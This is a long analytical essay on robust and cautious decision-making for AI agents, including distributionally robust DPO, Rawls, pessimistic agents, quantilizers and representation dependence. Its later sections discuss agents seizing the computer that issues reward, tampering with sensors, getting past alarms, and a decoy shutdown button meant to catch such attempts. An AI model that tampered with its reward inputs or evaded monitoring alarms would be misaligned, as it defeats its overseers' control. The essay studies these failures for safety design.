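Designers can apply a worst-case rule without explicit groups by defining a set of distributions and guarding against the worst one, as in maxmin expected utility. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to people's preferences between responses. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. DPO makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with a reference model.

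Users may not share the preferences in the training data. Xu and colleagues therefore minimise the highest expected loss under any distribution P in the uncertainty set

{P : D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ},

where P₀ is the distribution of the training data, D measures the difference between distributions, and ρ is the radius. One version of their method uses KL divergence for D, and the other uses Wasserstein distance.

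Any one-to-one re-description leaves the KL set unchanged, because the set depends only on density ratios. In *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) define the set using h, the ratio of the new density to the training density. The set contains every distribution for which the average of h ln h over the training distribution is at most ρ.

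Splitting cells doesn't change the worst-case loss if the parts have equal losses and the radius stays the same. We can turn any distribution over the old cells into one over the new cells by dividing each cell's probability among its parts in their training proportions, which leaves the divergence unchanged. Merging the parts back together can't increase the divergence. If the parts have unequal losses, the worst distribution can shift probability towards the worse part, so the worst-case loss may rise but can't fall.

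In practice, the KL version gives examples with higher losses more weight, in proportion to exp(lossᵢ/τ) for example i, where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 0.05, an example whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the weight. But an example absent from the data gets no weight, because its density ratio would be infinite. The set doesn't depend on a metric partly because it leaves out preferences that nobody recorded, however similar they are to recorded ones.

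Wasserstein distance can include such preferences. It measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In the simplest version, each portion of probability is multiplied by the distance it moves, and the results are added. For example, moving 4% of mornings from 1 °C to −1 °C gives a distance of 0.04 × 2, or 0.08. In Fahrenheit, the same change gives 0.144, so a set with a radius of 0.1 includes it only when temperatures are in Celsius. Adjusting the radius, like adjusting a density threshold, corrects only for uniform stretching.

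The dependence on a metric remains in the version that Xu and colleagues train. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

ρ × √(average squared slope of the loss with respect to the input).

If we double the scale of one input coordinate, the slope along it halves. When the other slopes are zero, its contribution to this penalty halves too. A model that relies on that coordinate then seems less vulnerable, although the texts and the model's answers haven't changed.

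However, a Wasserstein distance doesn't always bring in a meaningful geometry. Jian and Yang's groups have no natural order, so they set the distance between any two different groups to 1. The Wasserstein distance then equals total variation, which doesn't change when we rename the groups. For prompts, they use straight-line distance between embeddings. They treat different responses as infinitely far apart, so their worst case can contain an altered prompt but never an altered response. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the form of the uncertainty set determines which shifts it protects against, and that the chosen distance between examples may not reflect what people find similar.

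Xu and colleagues first tested their methods on preferences built from scores for fear and anger. They trained the models on preferences that mainly rewarded fear, then shifted the evaluation towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best when evaluated on preferences close to the training ones but got much worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions remained stable.

They also trained larger models on preferences from an automatic scorer and tested them on public benchmarks. The table gives scores for instruction following (IFEval), difficult mathematics (MATH) and multi-step reasoning (MuSR), with one setting of each robust method.

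| Model size and training | IFEval | MATH | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, DPO | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 1 billion, KL | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 1 billion, Wasserstein | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 3 billion, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion, KL | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 3 billion, Wasserstein | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 8 billion, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 8 billion, KL | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

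The KL version clearly improved instruction following at all three model sizes and mathematics at the two larger ones, but lowered the largest model's MuSR score. Xu and colleagues didn't train a Wasserstein version of the largest model because of the computation required.

Jian and Yang later retested the Wasserstein version, this time measuring accuracy in the worst group. With a small Qwen model, it beat ordinary DPO in all five settings, by 2.4 to 6.4 percentage points. With a small LLaMA model, it was worse in four of the five, by 1.5 to 2.6 points. Training against one kind of worst case therefore doesn't reliably improve performance on another.

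The verdicts changed in these cases, since different uncertainty sets led to different trained models. But the cases don't show how much re-description matters in practice, because the KL and Wasserstein versions also use different approximations and settings. A cleaner experiment would keep the data, model and radius fixed and change only the measure of distance between inputs.

Jian and Yang give one exact example of how the choice of possibilities changes the best answer. DPO's loss depends on a margin, which measures how much more strongly the trained model favours the preferred response than the reference model does. In ordinary DPO, a larger margin always lowers the loss. If the worst case allows a fraction r of the preference labels to be wrong, with r below one half, the best margin is ln((1 − r)/r), which is about 4.6 for r = 1% and 2.9 for r = 5%. The result depends on someone deciding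 that labels can be wrong and how often, but it doesn't involve any distance between texts.

Guarding against every reweighting of the data can also make a model too cautious. Zhu and colleagues point out that mislabelled examples often have high losses, so they can dominate the KL version's worst case. They scale each loss by an estimate of how closely the example resembles responses that people prefer. Adding this scaling to ordinary DPO raised one model's win rate from 72.9% to 75.4% and another's from 74.8% to 75.4%, although the second gain was smaller than the variation between runs. The method needs a trusted collection of human-preferred responses, which serves as a second reference distribution for deciding which bad cases to prioritize.

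### Rawls's worst-off position

John Rawls's difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), applies a similar rule to social institutions. It permits inequalities in income, wealth and authority only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Rawls identified the least advantaged by comparing representative social positions, such as that of an unskilled worker, rather than individuals. He compared these positions by the prospects that someone in each can expect over a lifetime.

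Rawls proposed two ways to define the least advantaged group. It could include everyone whose income and wealth are no higher than the average for unskilled workers, or everyone with less than half the median income and wealth. He acknowledged that any such cut-off is partly ad hoc.

Rawls used positions mainly because the principle is meant for judging a society's basic structure, the system of major institutions that shapes people's prospects. He thought it a mistake to judge separately each rise or fall in a person's circumstances that results from choice or luck. If the institutions are just and people follow their rules, the resulting distribution is just too, whoever ends up where. Positions also make the principle practical, because citizens can estimate the prospects of unskilled workers but can't keep track of everyone's changing circumstances. Rawls also thought that, past some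 point, philosophical argument could not justify finer distinctions.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected to Rawls's use of groups to define the worst off. Rawls derives his principles from an imagined choice by people who don't know their place in society, and he argues that they would choose cautiously. Nozick replied that each of them should then care about the worst-off individual, because each will live as an individual, not as a group's representative. He saw that this would make the justice of institutions depend on how the unhappiest depressive fares. But he thought that switching to groups merely to avoid this result was ad hoc, and he asked why the relevant groups shouldn't include depressives, alcoholics or paraplegics.

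Rawls measures advantage by primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, rather than happiness, so a wealthy person with depression is not among the least advantaged. This measure doesn't account for a person with paraplegia, who may need much more money than others to live equally well. He sets such cases aside by assuming that everyone's needs fall within a normal range. His grouping depends on what he counts as an advantage and which people he considers first.

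The boundary can change which policy the principle selects. Suppose one policy gives every unskilled worker an expected income of 20,000 a year. Another gives nine-tenths of them 24,000 and the remaining tenth, who live in declining regions, 5,000. The second policy's average is 22,100, so it is better for the representative unskilled worker. If workers in declining regions count as a separate position, the principle selects the first policy. This example is hypothetical, and neither Rawls nor Nozick measured how often moving the boundary would change the ranking of real policies.

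Rawls gave one rule for adding positions. He usually considered only equal citizenship and levels of income and wealth, but if a society bases unequal basic rights on sex or race, he also counted the positions this creates. The finer grouping then follows distinctions that the institutions themselves make, so it is less arbitrary than a list drawn up by an observer. But the rule wouldn't separate the workers in declining regions, because they have the same basic rights as everyone else.

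## Agents that become pessimistic where things are unfamiliar

Some cautious agents are designed to use their experience to determine which possibilities matter, so nobody has to group the possibilities or list dangerous things in advance. Such an agent acts much like an ordinary maximiser where it has plenty of experience. If its experience leaves several possibilities open, it prepares for the worst of them or asks for help. But each design still needs a rule for deciding which possibilities remain open, and that rule can depend on how the agent describes its situation.

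### A worst case over credible world models

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent for environments so complex that nobody can define all the bad outcomes. The agent starts with a countable set of world models. Each model gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, based on everything the agent has seen and done so far. The models needn't share a set of states, because they only have to predict observations and rewards. The agent gives each model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

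At each step, the agent takes the models with the highest current weights until their total weight exceeds a fixed number β between 0 and 1. It then finds the policy, or rule for choosing acts, with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. Suppose the courier has three models with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The hill road would earn 9 under the first, 7 under the second and 1 under the third, while the valley road would earn 5 under all three. With β = 0.8, the courier considers only the first two models and takes the hill road. With β = 0.95, it also considers the third and takes the valley road.

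Because pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who can be a person or a policy that the designers trust. The agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor, in proportion to their weights, and calculates what the sampled mentor would earn in the sampled world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the next act. The mentor also chooses if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible, whereas ordinary maximin gives no guidance when all acts tie at the worst outcome.

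Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They assume that the true world model and the mentor's policy are among those the agent considers.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. An event here is any set of histories that end with an act, such as all histories in which the courier takes the hill road after seeing ice. For an event E that meets a condition described below, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own act is at least

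1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)),

where μ is the true world model, w(μ) is its prior weight and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event.

The proof uses a second model, μ_E, which makes the same predictions as μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the two models predict every observation equally well, so the ratio of μ_E's weight to μ's stays at its prior value, c_E. The models the agent leaves out have a total weight below 1 − β, so it can't leave out μ_E while μ_E's weight is above 1 − β. Under μ_E, any act that causes E has a value of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or, if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, lets the mentor choose.

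This can fail only if misleading observations lower the weight of μ, and with it the weight of μ_E, so far that μ_E drops out. The probability that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k, so a fall to a hundredth has a probability of at most 1 in 100. This gives the bound above, in which c_E w(μ) is the prior weight of μ_E. If that weight is 1 in 1,000 and the designers accept a 1% risk of failure, β must be at least 0.99999.

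The set of models must contain μ_E for the proof to work. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory. The theorem then covers any event that a program can check for while simulating the world within those limits, even if the designers don't know what the event is or how to describe it.

### Which events the theorem protects against

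The set includes models in which disaster follows a drive on ice, a drive on any wet road, or a drive on some strange mixture of conditions like Goodman's grue. It covers so many events that the designers don't seem to need a partition, but the theorem only says that for each event there is a high enough β. No single β below 1 is high enough for every event in an infinite class. The weights of all the models add up to 1, so fewer than 1/(1 − β) models can each have a weight above 1 − β, which is fewer than 100 when β = 0.99. The agent's set may also contain models with lower weights, which lead it to avoid other events, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

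The prior determines which events the proof covers. In a summary of the paper, Cohen notes that less simple events need a higher β (michaelcohen, 2020). Suppose each extra binary digit in a model's program halves its prior weight. If a check for E adds 10 digits to the program for μ, then c_E is about 1 in 1,000. In a programming language without a built-in term for ice, the same check might add 30 digits, making c_E about 1 in a billion. For the same bound on the risk, 1 − β would then have to be about a million times smaller. The theorem holds in both languages as β approaches 1, but the designers have to pick a value of β, and the events the proof covers at that value depend on the language.

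More experience doesn't remove this difference. Cohen and Hutter point out that designers can let the mentor act for a while first, which can greatly raise the weight of the true model. But μ and μ_E make identical predictions until E happens, so c_E stays at the value set by the prior, even after a million safe trips without E.

Designers may be able to protect against many events at once by choosing a broad event that includes them. For example, an agent that never takes the hill road on a wet morning also never takes it on ice. Cohen and Hutter apply their theorem to the broad event "the agent takes an act that the mentor would never take". If a program can check for this event within the limits, the probability that the agent avoids it forever approaches 1 as β approaches 1.

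However, the theorem protects only against events without a precedent, and broad events tend to happen early. Suppose the mentor has often taken the hill road in rain but never on ice. If rain and ice are merged into "wet", then "hill road on a wet morning" has already happened, and the theorem doesn't discourage it. "Hill road on ice" has not happened, so the theorem can protect against it, but only if the model that predicts disaster after it has enough weight of its own. Merging cells can therefore remove the protection by supplying a precedent, much as it makes an icy morning familiar to an agent that counts cases. The agent doesn't have to choose one partition, but its prior has to divide limited weight among events from all of them.

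The agent also has no information about which unprecedented events are harmful. If β is high enough to include a model of disaster for each of the courier's 1,000 road surfaces, the courier may have to wait for the mentor to drive on every one. Each time the mentor drives on a new surface and still earns a reward, the observation rules out one of these models. Cohen says it isn't clear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for us to be confident that it's safe. Rohin Shah, commenting on the summary, adds that the agent might always defer to the mentor.

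According to michaelcohen, the theorem can also apply to "takes an act that will eventually lead to E", since this is itself an event. But working out an act's distant effects may take far more computing than checking whether E has happened, which can put this broader event outside the class of events the theorem covers.

In one of the paper's examples, a mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns ½, so the agent learns to favour heads. However high β is, an observer who watches the choices will eventually become 99% certain that the coin isn't fair. A program can easily check for this event, so with a high enough β the agent probably won't make the choice that finally convinces the observer. Since the event is certain to happen, the mentor will probably make that choice, although the agent's earlier choices supplied most of the evidence.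 The agent's caution applies to each act separately, so a long sequence of acts can still produce something new.

Infra-Bayesian agents, introduced by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, apply maximin within each hypothesis. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), an imprecise belief is a closed convex set of probability distributions, and the agent values acts over it by maxmin expected utility. A hypothesis can leave some questions open, so the agent doesn't need a complete model of the true world. Suppose one hypothesis says only that 40% of mornings are wet, and another adds that a tenth of the wet mornings are icy. As before, the courier's hill road is worth 6 under the first and 8.88 under the second. An agent with low regret on every hypothesis will earn, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. The guarantee depends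 on which distinctions the hypotheses include. It is 6 if the list contains only the first hypothesis, and 8.88 if it also contains the second. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues for these agents over standard ones.

### A worst case over utility functions

Jeremy Gillen's soft optimiser guards against mistakes in the goal instead of mistakes about the world. Its designers have an imperfect estimate of how good each policy π is, on a scale from 0 to 1. They express the estimate as a probability density φ(v | π) over the possible values v. They also have a reference distribution γ over ordinary policies, such as a model of how people behave. By testing the estimate on ordinary policies, they get an upper limit B on its average error:

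average over γ of −log φ(V(π) | π) ≤ B,

where V is the true utility function. The error is small for a policy if φ gave a high density to its true value.

The agent then chooses a new distribution p over policies. If p makes no policy more than 1/q times as probable as γ does, the average error can't grow by more than the same factor, by the argument that bounds a quantilizer's hidden costs. That argument needs errors that are never negative, so Gillen adds a suitable constant C. The true utility function must therefore belong to the set

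G(p) = {V : average over p of −log φ(V(π) | π) + C ≤ (B + C)/q}.

The soft optimiser chooses the distribution with the best worst case over this set:

maximise over p the minimum over V in G(p) of the average over p of V(π).

A more selective p has a smaller q, which allows more utility functions and makes the worst case worse. This penalty determines how hard the agent should optimise.

Jessica Taylor earlier analysed a simpler version that illustrates the balance with numbers. Suppose the estimated values of ordinary policies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their average error is at most 0.02. If the agent picks at random from the top fraction q, the average estimate is 1 − q/2. In the worst case, all the error falls on the chosen policies, and the true average is 1 − q/2 − 0.02/q. This is highest at q = 0.2, where the guaranteed average is 0.8. If better tests lowered the error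 limit to 0.005, the best q would be 0.1 and the guarantee would rise to 0.9.

Renaming the policies doesn't affect Gillen's formula. Measuring utility from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 doesn't affect it either, because this raises B and lowers C by the same amount. The guarantee doesn't use any distance between policies, but it does depend on the distribution γ, because the designers must test the estimate on policies drawn from it. An estimate that does well on typical human plans may do badly on plans drawn evenly from everything a robot could do.

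With the simpler limit on the error, the best distribution is always a quantilizer. Gillen's version can also exclude policies with high but very uncertain estimates, so its choices depend on where φ is uncertain. He suggests that φ could become more uncertain the further a state of the world is from the training data, and he expects a program to learn this rule easily.

The courier from the earlier example has logged only one trip, at 2 °C with a visibility of 1 km. One plan leads over a pass that is 10 °C colder, and another leads through fog that cuts visibility to 0.1 km. The estimated values are 0.9 for the pass and 0.8 for the fog. In this simplified calculation, the courier subtracts 0.02 from each plan's value for every unit of distance from the logged trip and chooses the plan with the higher result.

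| Unit of visibility | Pass | Fog | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70 | 0.8 − 0.018 = 0.782 | Fog |
| Hundreds of metres | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70 | 0.8 − 0.18 = 0.62 | Pass |

So "further away" isn't a simple rule until someone chooses a metric. The tests on ordinary policies may not help with this choice, because those policies lead mostly to states near the training data, where both versions are fairly certain. Gillen's guarantee would hold for either version, as long as B is correct for it, but the agent could choose different plans and count on different amounts.

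Many other ways to restrain an optimiser, including the KL penalty for language models, also amount to optimising for the worst case over some set of reward functions. Gillen's version has the advantage that measured errors determine the size of the set.

### Asking for help when the nearest case is far away

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use distance instead of an explicit worst case over models. At each step, their agent receives an input, a list of n numbers describing its situation, and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff of an act is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through all T steps safely. The agent never observes these payoffs. It learns only what the mentor would do, and only when it asks.

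Knowledge must carry over between similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. If x is the current input and x′ is another one, then using the mentor's act for x′ in situation x changes the payoff by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a fixed number and the distance is the ordinary straight-line one.

This assumption isn't enough alone. Plaut and colleagues imagine inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and divide that range into many short sections. In each section, one of two acts is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the agent asks the mentor 1,000 times. The agent never asks in at least 90% of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong act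 carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but about 450,000 of them leave the agent with roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn under the standard theory, which covers learning without catastrophes. As T grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe then approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor goes to zero. The algorithm picks a policy from the class, using the mentor's past answers to judge which policies are reliable. Before following the policy, it finds the nearest earlier input where it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor took the action the policy now proposes. If that input is too far away, it asks again. It also occasionally asks at random to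 improve its choice of policy.

To see the effect of units, suppose the courier plans for 1,000 mornings and records the temperature and visibility each morning. The algorithm's distance threshold is T^(−2/(2n+1)), which is about 0.063 for T = 1,000 and n = 2. In this example, the temperature is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 °C and the visibility is one of ten values from 0.1 to 1 km, so there are 50 kinds of morning, all of which occur. The mentor and the courier's chosen policy always take the hill road, and the example omits the random questions.

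If the courier records visibility in kilometres, neighbouring values are 0.1 apart, which is more than the threshold, so it asks once for each of the 50 kinds of morning. If it records visibility as a fraction of its sensor's 20 km range, all ten values lie within 0.045 of one another. One question then covers every visibility at a given temperature, so the courier asks only 5 times.

Asking less does no harm as long as the mentor always gives the same answer. But if the mentor would switch roads in thick fog, the courier may miss the switch, because after one clear morning at 4 °C it treats fog at 4 °C as familiar. The theory accounts for this risk with a larger L. If visibility affects safety by 0.1 per kilometre, it affects safety by 2 per unit of the new scale, so L must be at least 20 times the value that visibility required before. The limit on the agent's shortfall grows in proportion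 to L.

Plaut and colleagues describe their algorithm as "agnostic to feature embedding", meaning that it doesn't need to know how numbers represent the inputs. It needs only a nearest-neighbour distance, and they suggest that a novelty detector could supply a score instead. The algorithm doesn't need to know L either. This addresses the long run, because any fixed change of units preserves local generalization with a different L. As T grows, the threshold shrinks, and a courier that planned for more than about 566,000 mornings would ask all 50 questions on either scale. But if a map squeezes part of a scale without limit, no finite L may be large enough afterwards. Over any fixed number of mornings, whoever chooses the distance also affects how often the agent asks.

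Adding features also makes the limit on the shortfall shrink more slowly. With n features, the limit after T steps shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving this part of the limit takes 32 times as many steps with 2 features and about 2.2 trillion times as many with 20, even if 18 of the 20 have no effect on safety.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose acts change the states they reach later. In its example of why such an agent needs a mentor, one untried act leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without help or further assumptions. With a mentor, the agent can earn nearly as much as the mentor does and gradually stop asking for help, even with infinitely many states, but it still needs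 a metric that gives the distances between them. Two earlier methods, one by Kosoy and one by Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and colleagues, avoid the metric by assuming a fixed, finite set of states. Their limits on lost reward grow in proportion to the number of states, so splitting every state in two doubles the limits.

### Whether the agents are cautious about the right things

Armstrong doubts that quantilizers and pessimistic agents are as conservative as they look, and he finds them hard to calibrate. A setting that works well in one possible world may be disastrous in another, and the designers may not know which world they are in. His example is an agent that finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. The cautious choice is to leave the button alone if it starts a launch, but to press it if it cancels one.

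Cohen and Hutter's agent handles the button reasonably. If pressing it and leaving it alone each lead to zero reward under some credible model, the agent defers to the mentor. This works when both models have enough weight to be in the agent's set and the mentor knows what the button does. Their calibration of β is harder to defend, because the formula for a safe β includes the prior weight of a model of a disaster that nobody can describe. In his summary, Cohen suggests that a much lower β may be enough in practice. An agent might consider two explanations of its reward, one based on its operators' satisfaction and the other on which keys are pressed on a computer. If it acted only on the second, it might seize the computer. A pessimistic agent that also takes the first explanation seriously would expect this to make the operators unhappy, so it has a reason to cooperate even without a model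 of the exact catastrophe.

Gillen can answer the complaint about calibration more directly, because the measured error of his estimate determines how hard the agent optimises. Plaut and colleagues can reply that their algorithm sets its threshold from the number of steps and the number of features, without knowing how severe the dangers are. But the number of features depends on how the states are described.

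*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* questions whether designers need a separate rule for caution. If they have a reason to think conservatism will work, they can build that reason into the agent's probabilities and have it maximise expected utility, which also lets it weigh caution against other gains. But the post accepts that this fails when the agent's description lacks a key variable. It cites Stuart Russell's observation that an optimiser whose objective depends on only some variables will often push the others to extremes.

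A missing variable also weakens the three designs that add caution. If the courier's sensors can't tell ice from rain, the events that Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers can't depend on the difference. Gillen's tests may contain too few icy mornings to reveal an error. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's act depends only on the input the agent receives, so their guarantee doesn't cover a mentor who looks out of the window and sees the ice. Such a mentor could still save the courier, but only if something else prompts the courier to ask that morning.

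## Can the choice of description be settled?

Even agents that become pessimistic in unfamiliar situations rely on a description their designers chose. The designers wouldn't have to choose one if an agent's reasoning led to the same conclusions under every description. But Halpern and Koller proved in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* that such an agent can conclude very little beyond what follows by logic.

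### What an agent can conclude under every description

Halpern and Koller consider an agent that has some information about probabilities, such as "rain has a probability of at least 1/3", and wants to draw further conclusions. Many distributions usually fit the information, and logical entailment permits only conclusions that hold for all of them. An inference procedure permits more conclusions by selecting some of these distributions and accepting whatever holds for all the selected ones. The best-known procedure, maximum entropy, selects the most evenly spread distribution that fits.

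The probabilities that maximum entropy assigns depend on the description. If an agent knows nothing about an object and its model has only the property "colourful", the procedure gives "colourful" a probability of 1/2. If the model has the properties red, blue and green instead, and "colourful" means having at least one of them, the probability is 7/8, because seven of the eight combinations include a colour. The same problem arises when the agent has statistical information. If it learns that half of all birds fly, maximum entropy gives "bird" a probability of 1/2 when the properties are "bird" and "flies", but 2/3 when they are "bird" and "flying bird".

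A re-description, in Halpern and Koller's sense, matches each event in the old model with an event in the new one and preserves "and", "or" and "not". It is faithful if one event implies another in the new model exactly when it did in the old. For a finite set of states, the faithful re-descriptions are those that rename each old state or split it into several new ones, with no new state left over. A procedure is representation independent if it leads to the same conclusions before and after every faithful re-description.

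The theorem concerns agents whose only information is that some event T is certain. If a representation-independent procedure concludes from this that

α < Pr(S) < β,

then logic alone already gives α ≤ Pr(S) ≤ β. So the agent can conclude that S is certain if T implies it, and that S is impossible if T rules it out. Otherwise, it can conclude at most that the probability of S lies strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the procedure works for sets of states of every finite size and for combinations of such sets.

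To sketch the proof, suppose the courier knows nothing about the weather, but its procedure implies that ice has a probability above 0.3. Take a new model with four states, and re-describe "ice" as state 1 and "no ice" as the other three. This re-description is faithful, so state 1 must have a probability above 0.3. We could also have re-described "ice" as state 2, 3 or 4. The courier has no information to translate, so it starts from the same position each time, and its procedure must give each of the four states a probability above 0.3. These probabilities would add up to more than 1.2, which is impossible. With enough states, the same argument rules out any lower limit above 0 on the probability of ice, and applying it to "no ice" rules out any upper limit below 1.

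When the information includes probabilities other than 0 and 1, the result is less complete. Halpern and Koller claimed in 1995 that a similar limit held for all information, but withdrew the claim after Jaeger showed it was wrong. One counterexample is an impractical but representation-independent procedure that turns "at least 1/4" into "at least 1/3" and otherwise draws only conclusions that follow logically. Halpern and Koller also prove that no representation-independent procedure can treat unrelated things as independent by default. With such a procedure, the courier can't conclude that the weather has no bearing on the weight of the parcels, even if nothing connects them.

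One response is that a description contains information, since people choose their categories for good reasons. Halpern and Koller partly agree, but they point out that two agents who have observed nothing could then reach different conclusions just because their sensors differ. If one agent has sensors for temperature and motion and the other has sensors for colour and distance, they could disagree about how far away a tree is, and each would have to change its mind if they swapped sensors.

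Halpern and Koller's solution is to require the same conclusions only under a chosen class of re-descriptions. Designers might let "colourful" become "red, blue or green" but not let "red" become "sparrow". The agent starts with a set of prior distributions. When it receives information, it replaces each prior with the distribution that fits the information and has the lowest KL divergence from that prior. Halpern and Koller prove that the conclusions stay the same under a given re-description if and only if the priors for the two models match, meaning that every prior for one model gives the shared events the same probabilities as some prior for the other.

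Maximum entropy starts from a single uniform prior, so the original states keep their probabilities when a re-description splits each of them into the same number of parts. If the courier splits dry, rain and ice by odd and even dates, ice keeps its probability of 1/3. If it splits only ice, the probability of ice rises to 1/2. A larger set of priors can remain unaffected by more re-descriptions. For example, with the set of all distributions that make the weather independent of the day of the week, the courier can split the weather states or the days however it likes, provided that no new category mixes weather and days.

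Each re-description that the designers add to the class may force them to add priors, which weakens the agent's conclusions. If they add every faithful re-description, the set has to include every distribution that gives each uncertain event a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and the agent can then conclude little more than what follows from logic.

### What the theorem means for familiarity and maximin

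Neither goal is an inference procedure, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to either. An agent that already has a complete reference distribution can convert it to the new description when states are renamed or merged, without inferring anything. Halpern and Koller likewise argue that once a Bayesian agent's prior is fixed, equivalent descriptions of the evidence lead to the same result, and that the difficulty lies in choosing the prior.

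A refinement does require inference. Suppose the courier knows only that rain has a probability of 36%, and its new model divides rain into drizzle and downpour. If a representation-independent procedure implied that drizzle has a probability above 1%, we could divide rain into 37 kinds, re-describe drizzle as any of them, and get the same result for each. Their total probability would then be above 37%, which is more than rain has. The same argument rules out any other lower bound above 0, so the courier can conclude only that drizzle has a probability between 0 and 36%. If it counts a state as familiar when its probability is at least 10%, it can't tell whether drizzle is familiar. Walley's bounds are more informative because they use counts, but computing them still requires a record of which trips were in drizzle.

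Maximin fares better because it doesn't use probabilities, and the theorem gives a reason to adopt it. Suppose an agent follows maxmin expected utility, knows only which states are possible, and wants a set of distributions that doesn't depend on the description. That set must allow any possible state to have a probability as close to 1 as we like. An act's expected payoff can then come as close as we like to its lowest payoff in any state, so the rule becomes ordinary maximin. But faithful re-descriptions never add a possibility, and the theorem has no assumptions about payoffs, so an agent that follows maximin still needs a list of possibilities and the right payoff for each.

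### Keeping the old description for evaluation

An agent could use its newest model to make predictions but keep its original description for judging them. The courier would predict which of the 1,000 road surfaces it will meet, translate the prediction into dry, rain or ice, and then look for precedents. Later refinements could not change the result as long as the translation stayed the same.

Holtman's version defines the reward only over the parts of the description most likely to last, which are the readings from the agent's physical sensors and the commands to its actuators, such as motors. Everything else in the model can change. A reading of 7 on a counter is still a reading of 7 after the agent switches from classical to quantum physics. The designers don't have to understand the rest of the model, as long as they can extract the predicted readings from it.

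The main objection, already raised against reward signals, is that the agent may manipulate its inputs. In Holtman's example in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the reward is a paperclip count that a sensor sends to the agent's computer. The agent can raise this count by making paperclips or by altering the sensor or the computer. If tampering could produce an enormous count, it would be attractive to the agent even with a 1% chance of success.

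Holtman suggests several partial remedies. Designers can cap the reward at, say, 5,000 paperclips per step, which limits what tampering can gain. They can also put alarms around the sensor and the computer, and penalise any breach. If the penalty is 200 times the most the agent could ever earn, even a plan with a 99% chance of avoiding the alarm isn't worth trying, because the expected penalty is twice the maximum gain. But such a high penalty gives the agent a reason to use resources to defend the protected zones, which could endanger bystanders. Holtman therefore adds a decoy, a button in a less heavily penalised zone that offers a large reward and shuts the agent down. An agent that finds an easy way past the alarms should try to press the button first. Some risk remains, because the agent's model of its own hardware may be wrong.

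The same problem affects an agent that wants familiar readings. If the courier puts its thermometer next to a heater, an icy morning looks like a mild one. The alarms would help, but they protect a particular sensor and computer, so the goal would name specific objects after all.

Keeping an old description also keeps its mistakes, such as treating ice as familiar because it counts as "wet". Raw sensor readings may well differ between rain and ice, which would avoid this mistake. But exact camera images almost never repeat, so the designers would still have to choose how to group them into cells or how to measure the distance between them.

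A fixed list of possible readings helps maximin because no discovery can add to it. But if any sequence of readings could follow any act, both roads have the same worst case, the sequence with the lowest reward. To rank the roads, the agent needs a world model that rules out some sequences, and it can't choose that model from past readings alone. Holtman notes that a lookup table of everything the agent has seen fits the record perfectly, even though it ignores what the agent does. He excludes such tables by preferring compact models, but which models count as compact depends on the language used to describe them.

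### Keeping only the distinctions that affect payoffs

The agent could also compute its description by merging all states in which its options have the same payoffs. If the courier has split ice into odd and even dates, the two halves have the same payoffs on every road, so the courier merges them back into one cell with 4 earlier trips. Every model that is detailed enough leads to the same cells, whatever further distinctions it contains. Programs that plan over many steps often use this method, called state abstraction.

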